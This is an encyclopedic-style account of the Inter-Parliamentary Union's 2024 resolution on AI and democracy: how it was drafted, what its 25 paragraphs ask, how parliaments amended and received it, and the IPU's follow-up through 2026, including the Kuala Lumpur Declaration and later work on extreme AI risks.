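# Reception and follow-up of the Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 resolution on artificial intelligence

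## What the resolution asks and what force it has

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the world organization of national parliaments. On 17 October 2024, in Geneva, delegates from its member parliaments unanimously adopted *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024) (the 2024 AI resolution), which also covers human rights and the rule of law. Its 25 numbered paragraphs make requests ranging from laws against deepfake pornography to a bigger say for poorer countries in setting AI standards. Lawyers call such texts soft law because they state norms but are not legally binding on states or parliaments. Any effect has to come from the parliamentarians who voted for the resolution, whose own chambers can pass laws and question ministers.

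### Who belongs to the IPU

A small group of parliamentarians founded the IPU in 1889 to promote peace through dialogue, according to its *About us* page. By November 2026, 184 of 189 national parliaments were members (IPU, 2026). Governments cannot join. Each country normally sends no more than eight sitting MPs to speak and vote, or ten if its population is 100 million or more. The MPs meet twice a year in the Assembly, which adopts the IPU's resolutions. The IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2024) give every Member Parliament ten votes, plus up to thirteen more based on population, so India can cast 23 and Tuvalu 10.

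Any parliament constituted under the laws of a sovereign state may apply to join the IPU, and the Statutes do not require its elections to be free. The legislatures of North Korea and Norway are both members. A request to "parliaments" therefore reaches some chambers that write the law and others that mostly ratify what the executive has decided.

The United States Congress was not a member of the IPU in 2024 and is absent from the list of 181 members in the official record of the October Assembly (IPU, 2024). It therefore had no vote on the AI resolution and no duty to act on it. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because Congress has the most direct authority of any legislature over many of the largest AI companies. The Governing Council, which decides on admissions, repeated its wish to readmit Congress, and IPU President Tulia Ackson of Tanzania told the Council that the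 Speaker of the House of Representatives had expressed an interest in possible membership.

Associate Members and observers also attend but cannot vote. The Associate Members are fifteen international assemblies, including the European Parliament, and may propose amendments. Observers, such as UN agencies and regional parliamentary associations, may speak when the chair invites them to.

### From draft to adoption

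Most of the work on an IPU resolution happens before the full Assembly sees it. The Assembly normally appoints two MPs as rapporteurs, who write a short draft and an explanatory memorandum. The draft goes to one of four Standing Committees, on which every Member Parliament has a seat. Parliaments can propose amendments until 21 days before the Assembly opens. The IPU's Forum of Women Parliamentarians has until the end of the committee's first sitting to propose changes that bring in a gender perspective. Once the committee has settled the wording, the Assembly votes without debating the substance. At that stage, delegates can propose only drafting changes and amendments that the committee has already rejected.

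The co-Rapporteurs for the AI resolution were the MPs Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania. *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024), the memorandum accompanying their draft, traces the idea to the October 2023 Assembly in Angola, where interested delegates began discussing what the launch of ChatGPT meant for legislators. Between January and March 2024, the two ran three online workshops for MPs. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila; Philip Thigo, an adviser to the Kenyan government; and Martin Ulbrich, an AI policy expert at the European Commission. The Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights first debated the resolution in March 2024. It met again from 14 to 16 October, worked through a long list of amendments and adopted the revised draft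 by acclamation. The Assembly adopted the resolution a day later.

### What adoption commits a parliament to

Article 12 of the Statutes limits the Assembly to "recommendations expressing the views of the Organization". Article 7 does, however, give Member Parliaments a duty to put IPU resolutions before their own chambers, pass them on to the government, encourage their implementation and report the results to the IPU Secretariat. Heads of delegation should also report to their parliament soon after each Assembly. The Kenyan delegation's report to its parliament on the 134th Assembly, for example, quoted Article 7 at length before covering the proceedings and resolutions.

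Member Parliaments have a duty to deliver the resolution and push for it, but the Statutes do little to enforce this. A member normally loses its votes if it falls two full years behind on its dues, and loses some of them if it sends only men, or only women, to two Assemblies in a row. There is no penalty for failing to act on a resolution, although the IPU does ask a rotating group of members each year what they did with its decisions.

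Rempel Garner and Lugangira explained why such a text is worth having in comments they sent to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in March 2024. They described parliaments as the bridge between internationally agreed principles and people's lives, because parliaments make the law and oversee the executive. They argued that governments too often negotiate abroad without consulting their legislatures, and that gaps in implementation are the logical result. On this view, a text that legislators have negotiated among themselves is more likely to be implemented than one that diplomats hand them to ratify.

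The resolution's effect depends partly on how much influence a handful of MPs have at home. A delegation of eight cannot commit a chamber of several hundred. In many systems the government also decides which bills get parliamentary time, so even a majority that likes the resolution may have no easy way to act on it. Holding hearings and questioning ministers is easier, and a single committed MP can do some of this alone.

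### The 25 operative paragraphs

The resolution's preamble gives the Assembly's reasons, and the 25 operative paragraphs that follow contain its requests. Twelve of them address parliaments by name (two of these also address the IPU), one addresses the IPU alone, and twelve name nobody. Some of those that name nobody are still clearly meant for legislators, such as the call for "legislative action" in paragraph 10. But in paragraph 20 the Assembly only "notes" the need for independent and ethical research on AI, and it is unclear who would have to do what.

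**Legal frameworks, transparency and redress (4 to 6, 22).** In paragraph 4 the Assembly calls on parliaments to "adopt or maintain" strong legal frameworks for the responsible creation, deployment and use of AI, and to contribute to global standards. A parliament that thinks its present law is good enough can rely on the word "maintain". Under paragraph 5, the frameworks should provide transparency about AI systems in operation, accountability for the public and private bodies that use them, and recourse for people whose rights the technology violates. In paragraph 6 the Assembly asks parliaments to work with civil society and researchers to find loopholes that AI opens in existing legal protections for democracy, human rights, the rule of law and state sovereignty.

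In paragraph 22, the Assembly urges standards that would require companies to disclose their use of data and the decision-making processes in their AI applications. In the more sharply worded preamble, the delegates expressed alarm that big technology companies have lobbied extensively for rules that may mainly benefit them and to keep control of training data. No operative paragraph addresses lobbying or control of training data.

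**Gender-based violence, bias and deepfakes (7 to 11).** This is the most concrete part of the text. The Assembly wants parliaments to give priority to preventing violence and discrimination against women that AI generates or makes easier, and paragraph 7 lists the means: better content moderation, reporting channels that work, and procedures for removing illegal content. Paragraph 8 is about getting more girls and women into scientific and technical education and careers, and paragraph 9 is about discrimination that stems from bias in training data and algorithms. In paragraph 10 the Assembly urges legislation to prevent both the making and the spreading of intimate deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio that AI fabricates). For other AI-generated material that propagates hate speech or incites violence, the request covers distribution only. Paragraph 11 adds tools for checking an image's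 origin and authenticity, and protection of personal data.

Paragraph 10 is also one of the few requests an outsider could check, since a country either has a law against intimate deepfakes or doesn't. It is harder to judge whether a parliament has a "strong" legal framework.

Neither elections nor disinformation appears in any operative paragraph, which is odd given the resolution's title. The preamble does have several lines on misinformation and disinformation undermining democratic institutions, though, and Rempel Garner and Lugangira list election interference among the main concerns of a workshop that the IPU held during its March 2024 Assembly. A parliament worried about a fabricated video of a candidate would find only the provenance tools in paragraph 11 and, if the video is sexual, hateful or violent, paragraph 10.

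**Parliamentary capacity (13, 14, 17).** The Assembly asks parliaments to put AI high on their agendas and keep their policies up to date with the technology. To support this, paragraph 14 calls for training for members and staff, specialized bodies, new forms of dialogue with engineers, academics and companies, and platforms for parliaments to share what they know. Paragraph 17 repeats the call for education on the uses and risks of AI and extends it to the wider public. These measures are less demanding than new legislation, and a parliament can carry out most of them without its government. They also respond to a problem Ackson raised at the March workshop, that parliaments had to create a regulatory framework for AI "almost from scratch" while the technology kept changing.

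**Surveillance (18).** Paragraph 18 uses the resolution's strongest word, "unacceptable", for AI practices such as the use of surveillance and biometric categorization (sorting people into groups by their physical features) for "unwarranted political surveillance" and the collection of personal data. It asks parliaments to speed up efforts against the resulting privacy violations, but not to ban the practices. A government that watches its opponents can also always claim that the surveillance is warranted.

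**Data sets and models across borders (19).** The resolution asks parliaments and the IPU to argue against the "international decoupling of data sets and AI models", meaning a split into separate national or regional AI systems that do not share data or models. The Assembly says it is worried about censorship and the "walling in" of individual systems. It does not say which policies count as decoupling, so the wording could apply both to a state that filters its models' training data and to one that stops foreigners from using its models.

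**The Global South and the digital divide (1 to 3).** The resolution starts with international cooperation to spread the benefits of AI and reduce disparities in technological development (paragraph 1). Paragraph 2 calls for urgent measures on infrastructure, connectivity and skills, including the barriers that keep women offline, as a precondition for fair access. At the committee's March debate, speakers from two UN agencies had pointed out that 2.6 billion people still had no internet connection. In paragraph 3 the Assembly "insists", a verb it uses nowhere else in the resolution, that all countries take part equally in debates on AI standards, with an active presence of the Global South. The resolution provides no funding for any of these aims and names no body to organize the work.

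**Tasks for the IPU itself (19, 24, 25).** The IPU is to speak out against decoupling, look into ways of giving parliaments a voice in AI processes at multilateral organizations, and keep AI among its priorities through training and links with global initiatives. Paragraph 24, on multilateral organizations, takes up the complaint Rempel Garner and Lugangira had made to the UN about governments negotiating alone. The IPU need only "explore modalities", so a feasibility note would satisfy the request.

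The remaining paragraphs cover linguistic and cultural diversity in AI systems and their training data (12), retraining and support for workers affected by automation (15), public awareness (16), research on problems such as epidemics and climate change (21), and cybersecurity standards for AI (23).

### What the text leaves out

The resolution does not define AI. This probably made it easier for so many legislatures to agree, and it keeps the text from going out of date. It also means each parliament decides for itself what the requests cover, so one that passes a general data protection or cybercrime law can present that law as implementation.

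The resolution also sets no deadlines and creates no reporting duty of its own. Paragraph 6, for example, gives no date by which parliaments should have reviewed their laws. The Standing Committee separately decided at the same Assembly to hold a follow-up debate in April 2025, but for written reports the IPU has to rely on Article 7 and its general annual survey.

The other large omission is the most severe risks. The phrase "risks to humanity" appears once, in paragraph 1, which calls for mitigating them while maximizing benefits, and the Assembly never specifies which risks it means. The resolution does not address loss of human control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or shut down an AI system, and it does not ask for human oversight of AI systems' decisions. It also proposes no red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that should be prohibited outright. Paragraph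 10 comes nearest to a prohibition, but it targets a kind of image and does not limit what developers may build.

The resolution does not address losing control of advanced AI, though not for lack of contact with people who worry about it. Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to have warned of this risk, spoke at the first workshop, but Rempel Garner and Lugangira do not record whether he raised it there. A separate IPU resolution, *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems* (2024), does envisage a ban on weapons that function without human control or oversight. The Assembly adopted it on 27 March 2024 over the opposition of India, Iran and Russia.

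## How parliaments, observers and civil society responded

After adopting the 2024 AI resolution, delegations mostly just announced the result. They had revealed more of their views earlier, in a debate in March 2024 and in the nearly 200 amendments they submitted before the October Assembly.

### The March 2024 debate

The Standing Committee debated the subject on 25 March, four months before the co-Rapporteurs published a draft. MPs from 30 national parliaments and the Arab Parliament spoke, according to the IPU's *Summary Records of the Proceedings of the 148th IPU Assembly*. Lugangira told them that the three online workshops had drawn 204, 101 and 147 parliamentarians, from 110 national parliaments.

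Almost every speaker named both benefits and dangers of AI, and many described what their governments had already done. The Saudi delegate cited her country's place in two AI rankings, and the Egyptian delegate described a national AI council. These were short speeches by individual MPs, so they are weak evidence of what a whole chamber thought.

Delegates differed most over international rules. The Turkish delegate wanted binding regulation with sanctions, and the Arab Parliament's delegate wanted a convention. Iran's delegate said laws passed in some states should not become models for others. Tian Xuejun of China supported an international framework as long as it respected national ones. He objected to "exclusive blocs" and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The Ukrainian delegate was more worried about who would hold the technology, and compared AI in the hands of totalitarian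 regimes to nuclear weapons.

J.K. Waweru of Kenya was the only one to point out that much African knowledge passes by word of mouth, so it is missing from the internet, where developers collect their training data. He asked whether languages and cultures absent from the internet would die out. Rempel Garner singled out his remarks when she summed up.

Some speakers went well beyond what the Assembly later adopted. Bahrain's delegate wanted to halt the sale and use of AI that can identify faces and predict behaviour until suitable regulations were in place. The delegate from the United Arab Emirates asked for mechanisms to stop AI from overtaking human intelligence, and Benin's warned of an "algocracy" in which people hand decisions to machines and lose control of them. Indonesia's delegate cited the Center for AI Safety, a research organization that has called for making the risk of human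 extinction from AI a global priority. T. Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, had opened the debate by saying that people increasingly saw AI as an existential threat but that the reality was more complex.

The resolution does not mention losing control of AI, although delegates had raised it. None of these four delegations proposed an amendment on it. The Emirati parliament's only amendment was about job losses, Benin's parliament sent none, and neither Indonesia's three nor Bahrain's eleven mentioned loss of control or a halt to facial recognition.

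### How nine requests became 25

The July draft of *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024) had nine operative paragraphs, most of them a single sentence of two or three lines. According to the IPU's official results of the Assembly, 26 parliaments responded with 194 amendments, and the Forum of Women Parliamentarians added three. The 26 were about one in seven of the IPU's member parliaments, and three of them (Indonesia, Nicaragua and Pakistan) are not on its list of delegations that came to Geneva in October.

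The IPU (2024) published the parliaments' proposals, with the name of each delegation, in a compilation that has the same title as the draft. Comparing it with the IPU's text of 16 October, as the committee adopted it, shows where most of the additions came from. Of the sixteen new operative paragraphs, fifteen closely follow a delegation's proposal:

| Delegation | Operative paragraphs that follow its proposals |
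|---|---|
| Romania | 2 (digital divides), 8 (women in science and technology), 14 (parliamentary capacity, with Thailand), 24 (a parliamentary voice in multilateral processes) |
| Bahrain | 15 (jobs, with Sweden), 21 (research on global problems), 22 (disclosure by companies), 23 (cybersecurity) |
| France | 5 (transparency and redress), 9 (biased data and algorithms) |
| Sweden | 15 (jobs, with Bahrain), 20 (independent research) |
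| Thailand | 14 (parliamentary capacity, with Romania), 18 (surveillance) |
| Germany | 19 (decoupling) |
| South Africa | 12 (linguistic and cultural diversity) |
| South Sudan | 16 (public awareness) |

The exception is paragraph 7, on gender-based violence. Nothing in the parliaments' amendments resembles it, so it probably came from the Forum of Women Parliamentarians.

The resolution's final text is closer to a collection of national contributions than to a plan by two authors, which helps explain why it covers so much without setting priorities. Some of the most specific requests came from delegations that had thought about a particular problem. The Thai delegation, for example, supplied the passage on "unwarranted political surveillance", including the word "unacceptable".

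Delegations also rewrote what was already there. Some of these changes made the resolution weaker and others made it sharper.

In their draft, Rempel Garner and Lugangira wrote that the Assembly was "alarmed" that AI had "already had considerable impacts" on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. France and Romania wanted to call the impacts "negative" or "adverse". The committee accepted India's proposal to replace "Alarmed" with "Noting", and also dropped "already" and "considerable". These changes made the tone milder, but the committee also added examples of harm that the draft had lacked, including disinformation that undermines democratic institutions, an addition close to one of South Africa's proposals.

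The change in urgency matters more in practice. The draft asked parliaments to "quickly develop" strong legal frameworks and to "urgently review" existing law. Switzerland proposed the looser "adopt or maintain" for the frameworks, and Sweden proposed giving "priority" to the review. The committee accepted both suggestions, and the word "urgent" now appears only in paragraph 2, on digital divides.

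The draft resolution did not mention sovereignty. Nicaragua asked that state sovereignty be among the things parliaments protect when they look for loopholes in their laws, and the committee added it to paragraph 6. A new line in the preamble, similar to one Nicaragua had requested, says that any initiative to regulate AI should recognize national sovereignty. These additions suit governments that dislike outside scrutiny, but also smaller countries that do not want to import rules written elsewhere. The amendments do not show which concern persuaded the committee.

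**The Global South**

In their draft, the co-Rapporteurs insisted on including "perspectives from every region of the world", which one representative per region might have satisfied. Nicaragua wanted "all countries" and Azerbaijan wanted "equal participation". Paragraph 3 of the final text includes both ideas, which gives every country a claim to take part in its own right. India tried to replace "Insists" with "Underlines" but failed. Indonesia proposed dedicated consultations and regional forums to put this participation into practice, but the final text omits them.

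The Assembly stayed "alarmed" about technology companies. India wanted to replace the complaint about their lobbying with a reference to companies working "in a collaborative manner" on safe AI, and South Korea wanted to limit the complaint to "certain" companies. Germany wanted to add the companies' attempts to control training data, and Thailand wanted to add the manipulation of personal data, unethical marketing and biased algorithms. The committee sided with Germany and Thailand and used most of their wording, but only in the preamble.

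Paragraph 19, on decoupling, is the German delegation's text almost word for word. Iran and Russia proposed their own text on barriers between countries, criticizing "unilateral coercive measures" and sanctions on the supply of AI systems, but the committee accepted neither proposal. This makes it harder to read paragraph 19 as a protest against sanctions or export controls.

### What the committee turned down

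The lack of a request on elections is more surprising given the amendments parliaments proposed. Bahrain proposed a paragraph on legal mechanisms to protect elections from AI-generated falsehoods. France proposed one on disinformation campaigns, and Denmark and Thailand each tried to add disinformation to the paragraph on deepfakes. Germany wanted compulsory watermarks on AI-generated content to protect "the democratic decision-making process". None of these proposals reached the operative paragraphs, although a German delegate had pointed out in March that more than 60 countries were holding parliamentary elections that year. The IPU did not explain in its results why the committee accepted some amendments and rejected others. One possible reason is that hardly anyone defends intimate deepfakes, whereas parliaments disagree about what counts as disinformation and who should decide.

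Proposals for human oversight also failed. Finland proposed that officials should supervise the AI systems that public authorities use and take responsibility for them. Thailand asked for "an adequate degree of human oversight of algorithmic decision-making". France wanted dedicated bodies to supervise the development of AI. Each proposal would have given parliaments a more definite basis for legislation than a "strong" framework.

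The committee also removed or refused nearly every reference to other international texts. France, Germany, Lithuania and Romania wanted to mention the Council of Europe's new treaty on AI, and Pakistan, Romania and Thailand wanted to cite UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject. The preamble includes Romania's description of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, but does not name the compact. The final text names only two international instruments, the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in an opening line that China proposed.

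### Unanimity without a roll call

The committee approved the resolution by acclamation and the full Assembly took no roll call, so there is no list of who supported it or who was in the room. Of the 181 member parliaments, 129 sent delegations to the Assembly, and two of those, from Afghanistan and Myanmar, had no vote. At least 54 members therefore took no part in the decision.

The IPU's results mention no reservation about the AI resolution. This is significant because delegates did voice reservations on other matters. At the closing sitting, where the Assembly adopted the AI resolution, the delegations of Argentina, Palestine and Russia expressed reservations about how the Assembly had handled a separate emergency resolution, although they endorsed its text. India, Iran and Russia had opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons in March. The committee rejected some AI amendments from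 each of these three, and all of them attended the October Assembly, but none is on record as objecting to the AI resolution.

Unanimity is good evidence that no delegation present objected to the text strongly enough to oppose it in public, but not that delegations were enthusiastic about it. The resolution is not binding, and the committee had already removed or softened the wording most likely to cause trouble, so a delegate could support it without expecting to change any law at home.

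On the same day, the Assembly welcomed the AI resolution and a new IPU charter on the ethics of science in its Geneva Declaration, the closing statement of a general debate on science and technology. The delegates promised to "work for the implementation of these new standards", the closest they came to a collective pledge, though this too had no dates or way of checking. In her closing remarks, IPU President Tulia Ackson called the AI text "a strong resolution".

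### What delegations did at home

The most enthusiastic statement came from Canada, the home country of one of the co-Rapporteurs. The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2024) announced on 22 October that it had "led efforts" to get the resolution adopted. It counted more than 650 parliamentarians from 135 national parliaments at the Assembly, slightly more than the IPU's count of 631 from 129 parliaments and the IPU's associate members. The Group later reported on an expert consultation about digital policy in Geneva, in which Rempel Garner had taken part, and cited the resolution as one of several recent texts on the subject.

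The Canadian Group took longer to report formally to its Parliament. Its report on the October Assembly reached the House of Commons on 25 September 2025, eleven months after the vote, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. The group presented it together with reports on other IPU events, including the March 2024 Assembly. A general election in the meantime may account for some of the delay, but the Statutes ask delegations to report soon after each Assembly, and Canada had more reason than any other country to do so.

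The British delegation's group, BGIPU (2024), called the text a "landmark resolution", repeating the wording of a press release by the IPU (2024). Repeating the phrase helped to spread the news, but it cannot count as a separate British judgement.

In Denmark, the board of the parliament's IPU group publicly filed Rempel Garner and Lugangira's draft as annex 2 of its papers for 2024–25 and the adopted IPU text as annex 7, so a Danish MP or journalist could see what had changed. Filing a document is the first and easiest of the duties that Article 7 of the Statutes imposes, and it does not show that anyone debated the contents.

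India Education Diary's *149th Assembly of Inter-Parliamentary Union Concludes with Key Resolutions* (2024), an account of the Indian delegation's visit, named the MP Sasmit Patra as a co-drafter of the AI resolution. The IPU's documents name only Rempel Garner and Lugangira. The Assembly did appoint Patra as a co-Rapporteur that week, but for a resolution on illegal international adoption, so the site may have confused the two. Spiked Media's *149th IPU Assembly* (2024), a general account of the Zimbabwean delegation's work, noted that the Assembly had adopted the AI resolution.

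### Observers and civil society

UN agencies spoke at the March debate, before there was a text to endorse. Besides Lamanauskas, MPs heard from P. Sibal of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He described seven ways of regulating AI, ranging from general principles without enforcement to criminal penalties, and recommended combining them according to each country's needs. He preferred to start with a definition of AI, which he called important in any regulatory framework, but the resolution does not include one.

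The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA), which links legislatures across the Commonwealth and attends IPU Assemblies as an observer, reported the resolution's adoption in *Commonwealth Parliamentarians champion multilateralism and digital governance at 149th IPU Assembly* (2024) but did not assess the resolution. The article also described the CPA's part in an expert consultation on digital policy. A year later, the CPA gave more practical support by co-organizing a conference on responsible AI in Kuala Lumpur with the IPU, the Malaysian parliament and the UN Development Programme, as BGIPU reported in 2025.

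Other observers spoke about AI without commenting on the resolution. On the day the committee adopted its text, Ambassador Marie-Thérèse Pictet-Althann told the general debate that AI had immense potential for good but that unethical use was a threat. The Order of Malta (2024) published her statement in *149th IPU assembly*. The statement was about new technologies in general, so it should not count as an endorsement of the resolution.

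Civil society had little direct part in the negotiation. The IPU listed only two of the October observers as non-governmental organizations, an association of public auditors and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and neither specializes in AI or digital rights. MPs did bring campaigners' arguments to the committee. The Indonesian delegate referred to the Center for AI Safety, and Bangladesh's delegate cited Amnesty International's reports on how Facebook's algorithm had stoked hatred before the massacres of the Rohingya in Myanmar. He used the reports to argue for regulating the collection of biometric data, so that nobody could turn AI against a particular group.

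## What the IPU did next and whether parliaments acted

By October 2026, the IPU had followed up on its 2024 AI resolution by holding two committee debates on it, co-organizing an international conference, and starting a webinar series and a regularly updated record of what parliaments do about AI. It is much harder to tell whether any parliament acted because of the resolution.

### Advice on using AI inside parliaments

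Part of this work concerns parliaments' own use of AI, for example to transcribe debates or summarize bills, rather than laws about AI. By March 2025 the IPU had published its Guidelines for AI in parliaments, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Inter-Parliamentary Union Guidelines for AI in parliaments* describes as a framework for adopting the technology responsibly. In November 2025 the IPU added a Maturity Framework, which BGIPU says parliaments should use together with the Guidelines.

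There is some evidence that parliaments use this advice. At an IPU webinar in May 2026, Annelie Lotriet, deputy speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, described work to apply the Maturity Framework there. Most parliaments seem to be at an early stage. In a poll at the November conference, which the IPU reported in *From vision to action* (2026), no participant claimed to be advanced. An IPU researcher told MPs about a parliament where most members said they did not use AI tools, but its web traffic showed that they did.

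The 2024 resolution does not ask parliaments to adopt AI software, so buying a transcription system does not count as implementing the resolution.

### Tashkent, April 2025

The Standing Committee held its first follow-up debate on 8 April 2025, during the Assembly in Tashkent, Uzbekistan. The IPU's concept note, *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025), invited delegates to report what their parliaments had done since October 2024. According to the IPU's summary records (2025), nine delegations did so, as did co-Rapporteur Neema Lugangira.

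Much of what the delegates reported predated the resolution or was the work of governments. The Saudi delegate cited laws dating back to 2007, and the Indian delegate cited a technology programme from 2018. Thailand's delegate reported more recent work by parliament, where an ad hoc committee of the House of Representatives had recommended a national legal framework for AI.

Linda Reynolds of Australia was one of two delegates who linked events in their countries to the resolution. She said an inquiry into federal agencies' use of AI had implemented many of the resolution's principles. However, the IPU's tracker, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), dates the start of that inquiry to September 2024, a month before the Assembly adopted the resolution. The resolution could still have influenced the inquiry's final report, which came out in February 2025.

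S. Ouedraogo of Burkina Faso said the resolution's adoption had sparked a debate in his parliament, and that a minister had given assurances about protecting the public. The tracker records that the legislature questioned the government about AI in March 2025, but it does not mention the resolution. He made the most direct claim of influence in the IPU debate, although a delegate speaking at an IPU meeting has some reason to overstate the resolution's effect.

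Civil society had a bigger part in Tashkent than in the original negotiation. P. Chetty, who heads Research ICT Africa, called the resolution a landmark commitment but warned that turning principles into practice was difficult. A. Saebi of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which rates countries' AI policies, also welcomed it but wanted parliaments to go further and set red lines against predictive policing, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and biometric categorization.

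Delegates also raised problems that the resolution had barely touched. P.A. Aguirre of Ecuador said people had used AI to make sexist deepfakes of a presidential candidate in the campaign then under way, and that the electoral council lacked the money and technology to stop the deepfakes from spreading. Lugangira said AI companies comply with regulation in the Global North but face no similar rules in much of the Global South. She asked the IPU to explore global minimum standards and wanted AI on the agenda of every Assembly. Cambodia's delegate proposed a committee statement on digital governance, and nobody objected.

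### Kuala Lumpur, November 2025

The conference in Malaysia from 28 to 30 November produced a more practical text. More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries issued the *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), whose 13 recommendations to parliaments build on the 2024 resolution.

Several of them turn a vague request into a task. The resolution asks parliaments to look for loopholes in their laws. The declaration asks them to start with data protection, privacy, anti-discrimination and cybersecurity law and to identify what needs strengthening. Other recommendations are to:

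- assess how ready parliament itself is for AI, and draw up a road map
- create or empower bodies with a mandate to scrutinize AI
- hold the government to account for its national AI strategy
- hold evidence-based inquiries into gender bias in AI systems.

Recommendation 2 covers elections, which the resolution's operative paragraphs leave out. It calls for parliaments to bring political parties together to agree on rules for AI in political life, including simulated politicians, disinformation and campaigning.

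The declaration also goes further on safety than the resolution. Participants wanted governments, companies and others to agree quickly on safeguards and "red lines" for AI, but did not say what those lines should be. The request is in the opening text, and the 13 recommendations do not include a call for parliaments to put red lines into law.

Unlike the resolution, the declaration has a timetable. Participants called on all parliaments to provide a progress update by 1 June 2026, and on the organizers to publish a status report by 1 August. But they could not commit anyone to these deadlines. Some were staff, others came from devolved legislatures that are not IPU members, and no parliament had voted on the text.

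Some participants brought the discussion back to their own parliaments. The Parliament of Kenya has a report from its delegation, and the Senedd (Welsh Parliament) published its *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, which links a warning at the conference about over-reliance on AI to the Senedd's own risk register. These reports show that the conference reached people who did not attend, but they do not show that it changed any law.

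### Istanbul, April 2026

A year after Tashkent, the Standing Committee returned to AI at the Assembly in Istanbul. Its debate on 18 April concentrated on intimate images that people make with AI without the subject's consent, the subject of the most checkable request in the 2024 resolution. The committee then adopted a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), with four requests to Member Parliaments:

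1. Take steps to implement the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, choosing urgent areas in line with national priorities.
2. Name MPs and staff to take part in exchanges on AI policy and keep in contact with the IPU Secretariat.
3. Engage in regional and international processes on AI governance.
4. Give members and staff access to independent expertise and training, and use AI tools responsibly.

This gave the Kuala Lumpur recommendations the backing of an official IPU committee. The full Assembly had adopted the 2024 resolution, but it only "took note" of this motion, according to the IPU's results of the proceedings (2026). The motion also omits the red lines and both Kuala Lumpur deadlines, although the first was only six weeks away, so a parliament that read only the motion would not know it was expected to provide a progress update.

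The committee described the 2024 resolution as a mandate to act "across all dimensions of AI governance", but this overstates the resolution's scope, since the text leaves much out.

### Webinars and the July meetings in Geneva

The IPU then started a webinar series to support the Kuala Lumpur recommendations. The first, on 20 May 2026, was about how parliaments oversee AI. The second, scheduled for 25 June, was about sexualized deepfakes. The IPU also published a guide to such deepfakes in which, according to BGIPU, it urged lawmakers to act faster and more decisively. MPs and parliamentary staff could attend the webinars without any formal obligation.

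The meetings in Geneva from 6 to 10 July are a better test of paragraph 24 of the resolution, on a parliamentary voice in multilateral AI processes. The IPU co-hosted a side event at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held a panel at the AI for Good Global Summit and joined a session at the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on the information society (IPU, 2026). Participants included MPs from Jordan and Romania. The CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) linked the events to the Kuala Lumpur Declaration. Both organizations reported that many parliaments, especially in developing countries, lacked the technical advice they needed.

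The IPU did more than paragraph 24 required, since it got MPs into the meetings instead of only studying how to. However, MPs at a side event can make their case to officials but have no formal part in what governments decide, and neither organization reported that parliaments had gained a permanent role.

### Extreme risks and the Arusha Assembly

In autumn 2026 the IPU took up the dangers that the 2024 resolution had left out. On 29 September it published an opinion article by its leaders, including President Tulia Ackson and Secretary General Anda Filip. They argued that societies must decide democratically which AI risks to accept and which boundaries to set, as BGIPU (2026) reported. In October the IPU publicized a brief on what parliaments can do about potentially catastrophic risks.

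It also organized a webinar, *Extreme risks from AI*, and listed four areas of concern:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the command and control of nuclear weapons
- help for non-experts in developing biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

The announcement cited the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for outright prohibitions and a binding international agreement. The listed speakers included Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives and co-sponsor of a bill on oversight of advanced AI. Her inclusion is notable because Congress had no vote on the 2024 resolution. Although the IPU cannot make American law, it can give foreign legislators a way to talk to members of Congress.

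This is a large change from the 2024 text, which mentioned "risks to humanity" once and did not explain them. By late 2026 the IPU's general page on *Artificial intelligence* warned of "potential extinction-level events". But the change came mainly from the IPU's leaders and staff. Members had not voted on a list of red lines, and it is unclear whether one would get the unanimous support that the 2024 text did. Delegations had already kept human oversight out of that text.

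AI had a smaller place at the Assembly in Arusha, Tanzania, from 5 to 9 October 2026. BGIPU's preview, *153rd IPU Assembly to convene in October in Arusha, Republic of Tanzania* (2026), listed panels on military AI, AI and children's rights, and AI and work. The panel on work took place, according to webindia123's *Indian Parliamentary delegation continued its participation in 153rd IPU Assembly in Tanzania* (2026). The Standing Committee's resolution that week was about the rights of people with disabilities, and the emergency debate was about climate disasters.

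### What the annual survey can show

The IPU's annual reporting exercise is the nearest thing it has to a measure of compliance. Each Member Parliament must report about once every four years. The IPU's *Annual Members' reporting exercise* (2024) covers the last survey before the AI resolution, so it provides a baseline for what usually happens to IPU decisions.

Of the 37 parliaments whose turn it was to reply, 30 did (81%), and eight others volunteered answers. Among respondents, 76% said they had passed on the results of the 2023 Assemblies, 41% had held a debate about their work in the IPU, and 38% had passed a law, made a decision or taken other specific action in response to IPU texts.

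Even the 38% is probably too high, because parliaments assess their own follow-up and the figure excludes those that do not answer the survey. The IPU also defines follow-up loosely. One of its examples is a cybersecurity law that Liechtenstein enacted in May 2023, just two months after the IPU adopted its resolution on cybercrime.

In Istanbul, the Secretary General reported a 76% response rate for the 2025 survey and asked members for concrete examples in the 2026 round. The response rate does not show how many parliaments acted on the AI resolution. Canada's delegation mentioned action on AI and cybersecurity at the same session, but the three priority subjects were youth participation, human rights and climate.

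### How the IPU counts "more than 60" parliaments

The Istanbul motion states that more than 60 parliaments had taken "significant action" on AI by early 2026. The figure matches the IPU's tracker, which staff first compiled in February 2025 and update monthly with information from parliaments. The tracker listed 57 countries around the time of the Kuala Lumpur conference, 67 in April 2026 and 68 on 25 May, a little over a third of the world's national parliaments.

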